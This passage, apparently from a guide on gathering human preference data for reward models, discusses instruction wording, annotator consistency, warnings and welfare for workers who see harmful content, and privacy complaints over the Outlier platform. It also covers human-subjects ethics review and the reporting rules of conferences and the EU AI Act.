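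| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did more people judge by points? | Did more people judge by decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then tested them in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then tested them in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

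Displaying the number had a clear effect even though nobody told participants to use it. A real project can't do this, because it would need to know the scores it is trying to learn. Training is practical, but its effect did not always carry over to a different game. People who had learned to count points kept doing so with a spaceship and new rules. Those who had learned to judge decisions did no better than the untrained group. They reported more trouble concentrating, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation had worn them out. The untrained group also tended to judge by decisions already, which left less room for improvement.

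A new question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each vehicle ended up. The clearest change was that people judged more by decisions, which was the aim of a different question.

Reward models were usually better when annotators followed the assumed method more closely. However, annotators trained to count points did so accurately, and the reward models learned from their choices still performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to a mathematical problem with learning from points alone. A requester should therefore check whether annotators follow the instructions and also test the final reward model.

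These results come from a game, and the same wording may not have the same effect on chatbot answers. A single answer has no series of moves, so the difference between points and decisions mostly disappears. It could matter more when annotators compare long tasks carried out by AI agents, where a lucky result can follow a bad decision. The groups were also tiny, and the statistical tests compared individual choices. Dozens of choices from the same nine people are weaker evidence than the same number of choices each made by a different person.

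Examples in the instructions can also influence annotators. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) studied 14 language-understanding datasets and found that crowdworkers often reproduced patterns from the examples in their instructions. Those workers were mostly writing text, so the effect may be smaller when people only choose between answers. Even so, a requester should make sure that the better answer in its examples isn't usually the longer or more cautious one. Chance alone can cause this. If the longer answer is equally likely to be better or worse, then in about one of every nine sets of ten examples it will be better at least eight times or at most twice.

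Annotators may also answer differently if they know they are training an AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people sometimes override their own judgement to teach a system the norms they think it should have. In a bargaining game, people who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though this cost them money. An annotator might likewise enjoy a sarcastic answer but choose the polite one because they think an AI should be polite. Hiding the purpose would be a poor solution, but the instructions can specify which judgement the requester wants by asking either "Which answer would you want?" or "Which answer should the assistant give to everyone?"

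### Answers without a settled preference

Clear wording can't help people report a preference they don't have. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and give a different answer a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this also happens with preference data. They divide annotators' answers into four categories, illustrated here with cases from the PRISM dataset. In each case, one person gave the same model response different scores on a scale up to 100.

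| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example | What a requester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | The reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave such pairs out |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask about separate qualities |
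| Measurement artefact | A misreading, haste or a confusing task | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 | Fix the instructions or the screen |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Keep it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to tell these apart. A requester can show the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or check whether someone takes a consistent position across related items. None of these tests detects a difference in how people understand a word. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both may apply their own meaning consistently, so the requester has to ask them what they take the word to mean.

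The researchers sorted 44 cases from PRISM and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These figures don't show how common each category is, because the 44 were chosen for a difference of at least 15 points. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar remarks came out as non-attitudes. PRISM participants often scored several answers side by side, so a simpler explanation for some of these cases may be that a plain greeting looked worse beside a livelier one.

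Their broader estimate for PRISM is also weaker than it looks. They report that people scored about 20% of similar pairs (136) inconsistently, but only 65 of these pairs contained the same answer twice. In the other 71, people may just have given different scores to different answers.

The evidence on rewording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests had the same meaning, yet 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

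Averaging removes some of this instability, but not all. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3) because the changes cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Asking more people wouldn't have closed that gap, because either the wording pushed ratings in one direction or people saw a real difference between requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent.

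### Does filtering remove noise or people?

As described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Whether the new verdicts are better depends on what "inconsistent" means.

For this analysis, the researchers did not use repeated items. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

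inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random

Prompts on one theme can deserve very different ratings. Suppose one request about self-harm comes from someone who wants to keep a relative safe, and another asks for a method. An annotator who rates them 10 and 90 has a variance of 1,600, while one who rates both 90 because the subject is alarming has a variance of zero. The formula can therefore penalise annotators for distinguishing between the two requests.

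The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency. But part of the gap could come from people who rate a whole theme as dangerous, since they will look both strict and consistent. Dropping the less consistent annotators would then remove a point of view along with any noise.

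The number of changed verdicts should also be compared with the number that a random half of the annotators would change. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. A random half would also change some, because five people often split three to two. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how many of the 17 changes are related to consistency.

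The filter doesn't seem to exclude any demographic group disproportionately. Age, sex, ethnicity, education and politics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 annotators, although a sample of this size could miss small effects. There is no evidence that the filter improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave that question open. Stiennon and colleagues' attempt to filter workers by agreement, described earlier, brought no improvement.

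A better filter would repeat some comparisons exactly and drop the choices that changed before dropping any annotators. The requester can then look at the choices that flagged annotators made the same way both times. If these lean differently from everyone else's, the flagged annotators hold a different view, and removing them would change whose preferences the data represent.

### Long rules or short ones

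Long instructions make sense when the requester has a policy to apply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing abstract words such as "quality" with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete", and stating which matters more. Annotators can then look up how to settle a conflict instead of relying on instinct, and new recruits can learn rulings the team made months ago.

Paying people to read longer instructions adds little to the cost of each label. An extra page of 500 words takes about two minutes to read, or 62 cents at $18 an hour, which is less than two cents per comparison in a session of 40. Memory limits the length of instructions more than cost does, because people can't apply a rule they have forgotten, and few will search 20 pages for every pair.

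Adding rules doesn't necessarily leave less to the annotators' judgement. Buyl and colleagues point out that a new principle helps with pairs that the existing principles don't cover, but also creates new conflicts. Removing or narrowing principles reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs without guidance. A requester that adds a rule should therefore say which existing rules the new one overrides.

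Short instructions are better for questions of taste. If a requester wants to know which tone people like, labels made with a detailed rubric will mostly reflect the requester's own opinion. Brief guidance was also enough for Anthropic to train a useful assistant, though its reward model learned the annotators' tendency to favor answers that were confident but wrong.

No published experiment seems to have given annotators long and short instructions for the same chatbot answers and compared the resulting reward models. Without that evidence, a sensible compromise is a one-page guide that stays on the screen and gives the order of priority and the rules for ties and checking, plus a searchable list of rulings on hard cases. Bai and colleagues discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators in a daily chat. Rulings made in such a chat should also go into the list, because otherwise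 annotators who ask on different days may get different rules.

### Piloting and revising

A pilot can both test the instructions and measure how long the work takes. Paying 30 people $18 an hour to read for 20 minutes and then make 60 comparisons at three minutes each would cost about $1,800, far less than discarding a first batch.

1. **Try the task.** Two or more researchers judge 50 pairs separately, then discuss every disagreement. They write a rule for each kind of disagreement they can settle and mark the rest as matters of taste.
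2. **Ask what the words mean.** Ten annotators from the intended pool explain their choices aloud and define words such as "helpful" before they see the researchers' definitions.
3. **Compare two versions.** The requester randomly gives half of the 30 people one draft and half another, with the same pairs. To detect a change from 70% to 80% in how often people choose the more accurate answer, each version needs at least 290 choices, and more because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.
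4. **Repeat some pairs.** Twenty of each person's 60 comparisons show an earlier pair again, with at least 20 others in between and the answers sometimes swapped. This says little about individuals, since someone who repeats their choice 80% of the time will usually match on anything from 13 to 19 pairs out of 20. But 300 repeats per version can show which draft produces more stable choices.
5. **Find the cause of each disagreement.** If people misread a rule, the requester rewrites it. If no rule applies, it adds one. If people lacked the time or knowledge to check a fact, it pays for more time or finds experts. If they understood everything and still disagree, it leaves the rule alone and records the split.
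6. **Test the revision on new pairs.** Annotators may do well on the old ones only because the new rules describe them.

Problems will still turn up after the main collection starts. OpenAI found this with InstructGPT and kept revising its instructions throughout the project. Before adopting new instructions, the requester can ask annotators to use them to relabel 100 earlier pairs. If the labels hardly change, the old comparisons are safe to keep. If the changes are all in one area, such as medical advice, only the comparisons in that area need replacing.

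## Telling annotators about the purpose, risks and terms of the work

Annotators have to decide whether to take a job before they read its full instructions, and may discover only 20 minutes in that some of the answers they are judging encourage suicide. A requester should therefore describe the work, its risks and its terms in a short notice that everyone sees before accepting.

### A notice for a task with harmful answers

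Some comparisons have to include harmful answers, because otherwise the reward model has little basis for giving such answers low scores. Suppose the requester in the earlier pay example includes eight harmful requests in its session of 40. Its notice could look like this:

> **Comparing pairs of chatbot answers (about 2 hours 20 minutes, $42)**
>
> **The work.** You will read instructions for about 20 minutes, then choose the better of two answers to each of 40 requests. Most people need about three minutes per request.
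>
> **What you may read.** Eight of the requests ask for something harmful, and some of the answers provide it. These requests and answers include racist insults, descriptions of violent assault and encouragement to self-harm. There are no images and no sexual content. You will see a label before each of the eight, and you can skip any of them and still get full pay.
>
> **Pay.** You get $6 for reading the instructions and $0.90 for each comparison. If you need longer, we raise your pay to $18 for each recorded hour. We refuse payment only if we can prove fraud, and never because you disagreed with other people. You can appeal to [name], who does not check the work.
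>
> **Purpose.** Your choices will help train a chatbot for the general public. Our client is a technology company that has asked us not to name it. It may publish the comparisons without your name.
>
> **Your data.** We record your choices and the time you spend on each page. We do not record your screen, camera or keystrokes. After 12 months we delete the link between your choices and your account.
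>
> **Stopping.** You can press "Stop" at any time. We will pay you for the reading and for every comparison you have made, and you can still join our other projects.
>
> **Support.** [Name] answers messages within one working day. You can talk to a counsellor free of charge at [number] during the project and for three months afterwards.

Most people can read this in just over a minute. A shorter warning such as "May contain sensitive content" could refer to a political argument or a rape scene, so it gives people little help in deciding whether to take the work.

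The requester's software has to enforce the limit of eight harmful requests. If it drew all 40 requests at random from a pool in which a fifth were harmful, about one annotator in eleven would get 12 or more harmful ones. Paying for skipped requests costs little, because an annotator who skips all eight earns at most $7.20 for them.

Paying people who stop early costs little. If 24 of 250 annotators leave halfway through their comparisons, the requester needs 12 more sessions to make up the missing work. It still pays only once for each comparison, so the additional cost is 12 payments of $6 for reading the instructions, or $72 on a payroll of $10,500.

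### What task designers disclose

Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who had designed crowdwork with sensitive content, such as labelling hate speech or writing prompts meant to draw violent answers from a model. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and all but one were in the United States. Most had used Prolific, Mechanical Turk or both. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, each designer described one of their tasks in detail, including what they had told workers and what happened afterwards. The researchers sorted the transcripts into themes.

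The designers had no common standard for what counts as a warning. One said describing the task was enough. Another relied partly on keywords such as "toxicity", and a third mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. Others were more explicit, and one warned that the task could provoke "fear and depression". Some asked workers to confirm they wanted to continue, or reminded them partway through that they could leave. But one designer who told workers that quitting would not count against them also said they would lose their pay.

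Designers often guessed how much disturbing content workers could tolerate. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen such content online, while another decided with colleagues how severe it could be. Several learned about problems only when workers complained. One worker told a designer that the content had given him post-traumatic stress disorder, and others wrote to a different designer that they would have liked a warning.

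A feedback form at the end of a task can easily miss the workers the task upset most. One designer pointed out that workers who left early never saw the form, and another adapted a survey tool to show it to them. A third had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their difficulties.

Designers most often left out information because they feared it would spoil the data. They worried that a warning would influence workers' responses or drive away the sensitive people whose reactions they wanted. Some also feared that more screening and disclosure would shrink the pool of workers and delay the project. Few faced any consequences for saying too little. One said their company had guidelines on informing workers but would do nothing if someone ignored them. Another described a department that reviewed every task before launch, but this seemed unusual.

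Other designers thought that warnings improved the data. One had noticed more short, vague answers when workers were poorly prepared, and several believed that openness gave them a good reputation and attracted careful workers. Qian and colleagues call the choice between disclosure and data quality a "false binary", but they can't establish this from interviews without comparing data from tasks with and without warnings. The study is better evidence of how designers reason than of how often they withhold information, because it relied on self-reports from a small sample that included few designers from large commercial annotation projects.

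### Harm and protection

Qian and colleagues' review reports that studies have found burnout, changes in belief, PTSD and secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) among people who review disturbing material. Much of this research concerns content moderators, who may look at images and videos all day. It doesn't show how often reading eight violent answers in an afternoon harms someone.

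Text alone can be distressing. Four of the Kenyan workers described earlier, who labelled passages for OpenAI through Sama, told *Time* that the work had mentally scarred them. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, an article on ClassAction.org, reports that US workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform have sued over nightmares, insomnia and depression that they say the work caused. They also allege that nobody warned them about the nature of the work when hiring them, and that requests for psychological help went unanswered. The complaint concerns disturbing images as well as text.

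Scale describes its safeguards very differently. Asked about a separate lawsuit over pay, its spokesman said that people on sensitive projects get advance notice, can opt out at any time and have access to wellness programmes, according to *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*. A requester can check such assurances by asking the vendor how many people requested counselling, how long they waited and whether the vendor paid them for their time in sessions. The Sama workers said that pressure to be productive kept them from most counselling sessions, while Sama said therapists were available at any time. At $18 an hour, paying an annotator for a half-hour session costs $9 on top of the counsellor's fee.

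A warning gives people a chance to refuse if it is specific and comes before they have invested any time. It may also help those who stay to prepare themselves, but Qian and colleagues are uncertain how much it helps. A requester therefore shouldn't treat a warning as a substitute for reducing exposure.

Several methods of reducing exposure to harmful material were designed for pictures and sound, such as blurring images, showing them in greyscale or muting the audio. For text, the nearest equivalent is to hide an answer behind a label until the annotator chooses to open it. The requester can also let annotators opt out of subjects, spread harmful requests among ordinary ones, and avoid collecting more opinions on a vile answer than it needs. Researchers have also tried activities for annotators after the work, including mindfulness exercises, expressive writing and playing *Tetris* to disrupt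 visual flashbacks. Qian and colleagues note that crowdworkers rarely have access to such support.

No safe number of harmful texts per day has been established. A limit per session is not enough, because someone limited to eight harmful requests per session could read 40 by completing five sessions in a day. The requester should set a daily limit for each person and lower it if people report distress. Annotators who work for several vendors can still exceed the daily limit, which is another reason to tell them what the task contains.

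Letting annotators opt out can change the data. Suppose 30% of annotators are especially sensitive to violence and choose the more cautious answer 90% of the time, while the rest choose it 60% of the time. Together, they choose it 69% of the time. If two-thirds of the sensitive annotators decline the task, the figure falls to 64%, and the reward model learns a smaller difference in reward between the two answers.

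A requester can look for this effect without hiding the risk. It can check whether people who skip harmful requests judge ordinary answers differently from people who don't, and it can recruit more people from groups that often decline. Some bias may remain, because the requester can't know how the people who declined would have judged the harmful answers. The requester should report this limitation, but it doesn't justify exposing people to material they would have refused.

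### Client secrecy and unbiased answers

A company may have good reasons to keep its name from annotators. Task instructions can reveal what a model does badly and what the company plans to fix, so a competitor could learn a lot from a leaked page that names the company. Annotators who know the company's name may also try to choose answers that suit its brand.

Annotators can have strong views about what they are helping to build. Most of the Outlier workers interviewed for The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* believed they had been training their own replacements. One artist felt "internalised shame and guilt" about helping to automate their own ambitions. Others might happily improve a homework helper but refuse to work on a military system. Scale's customers include chatbot companies and the US government. In May 2026, it announced that the ceiling of its agreement with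 the Department of War had risen from $100 million to $500 million.

Requesters can tell annotators the purpose of the work without naming the client, which resolves much of the conflict between informing annotators and protecting the client's confidentiality. A description such as "a chatbot for the general public" reveals almost nothing to a competitor. The notice should also state any use that people might reasonably object to, such as surveillance or weapons, and whether the client may reuse the data for something else. Some annotators will still object to a particular company. If the client's name would probably matter to many annotators, the requester could disclose it under a confidentiality agreement before they start.

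A client may know who its annotators are even when the annotators don't know who the client is. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to give customers a contributor's name, location, education and work history to match contributors with projects or to show that it has confirmed their identity.

Vendors have little power to change this. An investigation described in Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive. Big Tech should be held accountable* found that a few large clients often dominate a vendor's business, with one technology company accounting for 48% of a vendor's profits. A vendor that dependent on one client can hardly insist on naming it, so the requester should specify in the contract what the vendor may tell annotators.

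The argument for withholding information to keep answers unbiased applies mainly to the question a researcher is studying. People who know that a project is testing whether they favour longer answers may start choosing shorter ones, and people who know they are training an AI may also answer differently, as described earlier. A useful test is whether the missing information could change someone's decision to take part. Researchers have to tell people beforehand about descriptions of assault, which many would refuse to read, but they can explain an interest in answer length afterwards because few would refuse over it.

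One designer told Qian and colleagues that newcomers might react too emotionally to a warning, and suggested introducing the warning the second or third time annotators did the task. The people with the best reason to refuse would then have read the material before being warned about it.

Explaining the work to annotators afterwards is most useful if they can still withdraw their comparisons. A requester can easily delete a comparison from a dataset, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder, so the explanation should come before training starts. The requester also has to keep a record of who made each comparison until the withdrawal deadline passes.

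### Tracking and identity checks on Outlier

On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, over how the company collects data about workers on the Outlier platform. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000 people. Two complaints went to the Austrian regulator and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main establishment in the EU. So the outcomes could differ from country to country.

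The first grievance is about trackers, small pieces of code that send information about a visitor to another company. In the Dutch case, a recording of one worker's network traffic from May 2026 showed connections to services associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). In the French case, noyb alleges that the analytics tool Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. A noyb lawyer asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks a worker is doing.

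noyb also objects to repeated identity checks by Persona, a verification company, which allegedly required images of people's identity documents and videos of their faces. Its last grievance is that Scale did not answer workers who asked for copies of their own data, a right under the GDPR. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reports that this happened to four people, according to noyb.

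Scale rejected the claims on October 28 as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. Popular AI noted that regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of November 3.

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter posing as a buyer paid $70 to someone offering European Outlier accounts to people in other countries. Identity checks help prevent such sales, but that doesn't mean a platform needs to repeat them or keep measurements of people's faces. Scale's 2025 policy allows the company to keep these measurements for up to two years after someone last uses the service.

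Fraud prevention is a much weaker reason for advertising trackers than for identity checks. Scale states in the same policy that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. An annotator may accept identity checks but still object to a social network receiving data about when they work.

Scale's own documents also complicate its answer about consent. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, but people must give it freely, which is doubtful if they lose paid work by refusing. Another is a company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against people's rights. Scale's 2025 policy gives legitimate interests as the basis for identity checks. Popular AI found that Scale's August 2026 notice gives the same basis for screen monitoring and explicitly does not rely on consent. Regulators may accept that basis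 for one tool and reject it for another, so they will have to examine the trackers, identity checks and screen monitoring separately.

Scale's screen-monitoring notice gives some useful details. On certain projects, Scale captures the screen about once a minute, which would produce around 140 images in the example session. These images may show private messages or other tabs. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. In severe cases, a single capture can lead to suspension or withheld pay. People who refuse monitoring can't do paid work on those projects, but they can still join others.

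A requester that uses monitoring should state in its own notice, separately for each tool, what the tool records, why, who receives the data, how long they keep it and what happens if someone refuses. It can avoid much of the problem by keeping advertising trackers off the pages where people work. Monitoring should also match the risk. Recording every screen may make sense for a project with confidential documents, but it is hard to justify when annotators are comparing two poems.

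### When annotators are research subjects

Some annotators have further protection because they are legally research subjects. In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule cover institutions that accept federal research funds or agree to follow the regulations. Researchers at these institutions must submit studies of human subjects to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks how a study treats its participants. A private laboratory not covered by the Common Rule may have no such duty, even if it gives annotators the same task as a university does.

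Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that whether a crowdworker is a human subject depends on whom the data are about. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them and using the results or by handling identifiable private information. A crowdworker who labels the verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence, not about themselves. The table applies this reasoning to preference data.

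| Project | What the researchers study | Are the annotators human subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators pick the more accurate answer to train a reward model | The model | Probably not |
| Researchers assign annotators to two pay schemes and compare their care | The annotators' behaviour | Yes |
| Researchers ask about people's values and compare their preferences | The annotators' preferences | Yes |
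| Annotators pick the answer they personally like, and the choices only train a model | Disputable | Unclear |

The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues on how wording and training affect people's choices clearly involve human subjects, and the researchers obtained IRB approval.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a crowdworker who labels data should have the same status as a researcher who does the same task. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. If providing information for research made someone a human subject, every member of a biology laboratory would be one too, because colleagues constantly exchange information that they use in research.

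The argument applies better to accuracy judgements than to personal preferences. A researcher can replace an annotator who checks a date, but not a sample of the public whose tastes the project wants to record. In the last row of the table, each choice is information about what a particular person likes, even if the researchers never analyse anyone individually.

Review boards also disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's guidance, under which questions about things or products may fall outside it, while Loyola University's guidance covers any project that interacts with participants and publishes the results. Shmueli and colleagues, whom they also cite, suggest treating all crowdworkers in machine learning as human subjects. Shmueli's team found that only 14 of 703 papers using crowdwork at leading language-processing conferences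 between 2015 and 2020 mentioned IRB review or an exemption.

The two sides disagree about how best to protect crowdworkers. Qian and colleagues want ethics boards to consider treating them as human subjects more often, especially when the content could harm them. Kaushik and colleagues reply that ordinary employees face risks too, and that employment and safety rules should protect people who are doing a job. But most crowdworkers are contractors, so they may have neither ethics review nor employment law to protect them. A requester should therefore give them a full notice whatever their status.

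Ethics review is often light. A study may qualify for an exemption if it involves a "benign" intervention, adults agree to it beforehand, and the researchers either record the data in a way that doesn't identify anyone or collect nothing that could seriously harm participants if it leaked. The institutional review board has to confirm the exemption. A project that keeps a link between annotators' accounts and their choices would probably have to show that a leak couldn't seriously harm them, which could be difficult if the choices reveal political views. The board would also have to decide whether reading descriptions of violence is benign. All the university designers in Qian and colleagues' study had received exemptions, and they described review as a hurdle at the start with little oversight afterwards.

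If a mistake happens after approval, such as a software fault that skips the consent page, the researchers should stop recruiting, tell the IRB, send everyone affected the information they missed, and let them withdraw their data without losing pay.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole. One team collects answers from crowdworkers, analyses only the model and publishes the data with anonymous identifiers. A second team then uses the identifiers to study how the workers differ. The first team didn't study the workers and the second never dealt with them, so both may avoid review, although a single team doing both jobs would need it. Researchers have already used published question-answering datasets in this way. Anonymity gives workers some protection from later uses of the data, but nobody independent has checked how the first team treated them.

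Kaushik and colleagues propose closing the loophole by extending the Common Rule to researchers who *release* information about people they have interacted with. They also want IRBs to consider related studies together, because a team could otherwise split its work into two applications. Preference datasets with annotator identifiers fit this pattern closely. A team that plans to publish one should tell its IRB and its annotators before collecting the first comparison.

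## Publishing how the data were collected

A requester knows who made its comparisons, what they earned and which workers it removed. Anyone else who wants to judge or reuse the data, or buy a model trained on it, has to rely on what the requester publishes.

### What a reader needs

A paper that reports how often its annotators agreed with the researchers should also report how many annotators the researchers removed and why, and whether they measured agreement on pairs they hadn't used to choose the annotators. Suppose a paper reports only that crowdworkers made 50,000 comparisons and agreed with the researchers 75% of the time. The annotators' true agreement rate could be 70%. If 100 people with that rate each judge 50 test pairs, luck will spread most of their scores between 57% and 83%. If the researchers drop the lower half, the remaining scores will average about 75%, but the same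 people will average about 70% on the next 50 pairs.

The sentence also doesn't explain what the annotators thought they were judging. The full instructions explain most of this, and screenshots can show the rest. Chalkidis learned from a screenshot of InstructGPT's labelling page that annotators had to check each answer separately for problems such as harmful advice or moral judgements before ranking the answers. Someone who has just ticked "harmful advice" may rank that answer lower than someone who only read the texts would.

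Readers should be able to tell who wrote the prompts and who judged the answers. Chalkidis counts about 10,000 InstructGPT prompts from hired annotators and 41,000 from OpenAI's customers, and finds it unclear how customers could have supplied comparisons without guidelines or training. The customers probably didn't supply comparisons; they wrote prompts, and the hired annotators ranked the answers.

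A paper should report how many annotators it used and where they were, because 50,000 comparisons could come from 20 people in one city or 2,000 people in five countries. The number of annotators can still mislead if a few did most of the work, as in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. A paper should therefore give the share of comparisons made by the most active annotators or, better, release a pseudonymous annotator identifier with every comparison. It should also describe how annotators were recruited and filtered, so that readers know who could not have taken part.

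An hourly wage based on the researchers' time estimate can be higher than what annotators actually earned, so readers need both the amount paid and the measured time annotators spent. They also need the name of any ethics board and its decision, which indicate whether anyone outside the team considered the risks to annotators.

### What the rules require

NeurIPS covers crowdsourcing in item 14 of its paper checklist, which Eldagla and colleagues reproduce. Authors have to state whether their paper includes "the full text of instructions given to participants and screenshots, if applicable" and "details about compensation (if any)". They may put this material in a supplement, but if the paper's main contribution involves human subjects, as much of it as possible should be in the paper itself. In item 15, authors state whether they described the risks to participants, disclosed those risks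 to the participants, and obtained ethics approval.

The NeurIPS checklist's question about pay used to be stricter. The 2021 version, which Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) quote in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, asked for the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants. Under the current wording, authors could give a sum per task, which readers can't convert to an hourly wage unless they know how long the task took.

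The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, asks for more in its responsible research checklist. Authors state whether they reported the full instructions, including any warnings about risks, and how they recruited and paid people. They must also discuss whether the pay was adequate given the participants' circumstances, such as their country of residence. The checklist also covers consent, ethics review, and the annotators' basic demographics and location.

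Two proposals from 2018 attach the information to the dataset instead of the paper. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators answer questions that include who collected the data and how they paid those people. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, which mainly describe the people involved, including the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and relevant training. Both are voluntary unless a publisher or employer requires them.

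The table adds the ethics policies of ICLR, another machine learning conference, and the journal publisher Springer, as Hawkins and Mittelstadt describe them.

| Rule | Instructions | Pay | Who the annotators are | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Full text and screenshots | "Details" | No question | Yes |
| ACL checklist | Full text and screenshots | Amount, and whether it was adequate | Recruitment, demographics, location | Yes |
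| ICLR Code of Ethics | No question | No question | No question | Yes, and it names annotators |
| Springer policy | No question | No question | No question | Yes, with reasons for any exemption |
| Datasheets | Collection procedure | Method and amount | Type of worker | Yes |
| Data statements | No question | No question | Demographics and training | No question |

None of these rules explicitly requires authors to report the measured working time, the number of people removed or the number of comparisons per person. Authors can therefore follow every rule without giving readers enough information to tell that the 75% in the example is inflated.

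The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, whether or not they publish papers. The summary is based on an official template, which has specific questions about web crawling. In its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, Google (2026) describes how its crawlers behave and what kinds of website they visit. The template has no comparable questions about annotators' pay, location or working conditions. The Act also requires technical documentation on how a company obtained and selected its data, but this goes to regulators on request and doesn't have to cover pay either.

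### Compliance before ChatGPT

Hawkins and Mittelstadt checked how far researchers followed such rules between 2018 and 2022. They searched accepted NeurIPS and ICLR papers for words such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk", then read the matches to find those that collected new data from crowdworkers. For comparison, they added papers mentioning Mechanical Turk from Springer's AI and psychology journals and from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The table gives the share of papers that disclosed each item.

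| Papers | Number | Ethics review | Pay | Consent | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% | 9% |
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% | 25% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% | 62% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% | 90% |

Psychologists mostly study the people who do the tasks, which partly explains the gap. Of the psychology papers, 95% studied behaviour, compared with only 15% of the NeurIPS papers. The gap was smaller among papers that studied behaviour, where 73% of the psychology papers and 45% of the NeurIPS papers mentioned ethics review. The NeurIPS figure is based on only 22 papers.

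In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that included a question about pay. The share of its crowdsourcing papers that disclosed pay rose from 12% in 2020 (4 of 34) to 54% in 2021 (26 of 48). ICLR adopted its Code of Ethics in the same year without a question about pay, and its share stayed at 13%. A general rise in concern about crowdworkers should have affected both conferences, so the checklist question probably caused the increase at NeurIPS.

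NeurIPS asked about ethics review in the same checklist, but disclosure rose only from 18% to 19%. Anyone who hires crowdworkers can report what they paid, but authors could skip the ethics review question if they thought it didn't apply, and many may have believed that people who label data are not human subjects.

These figures are out of date. The audit covers very little of the research on preference data since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and it can't show what happened after NeurIPS loosened its question about pay.

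### Reused datasets

Most papers that use a preference dataset didn't collect it, and the NeurIPS rules require much less of them. Eldagla and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from PRISM and Community Alignment. They had recruited nobody, so they correctly marked items 14 and 15 "N/A" under the guidelines. A separate item on existing datasets requires only proper credit, a licence and respect for the terms of use. Hawkins and Mittelstadt also left reused datasets out of their audit.

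Therefore, only the first publication has to describe how the data were collected, no matter how many later papers use them. If a company releases a dataset on its website without submitting a paper, no conference checklist ever covers its collection.

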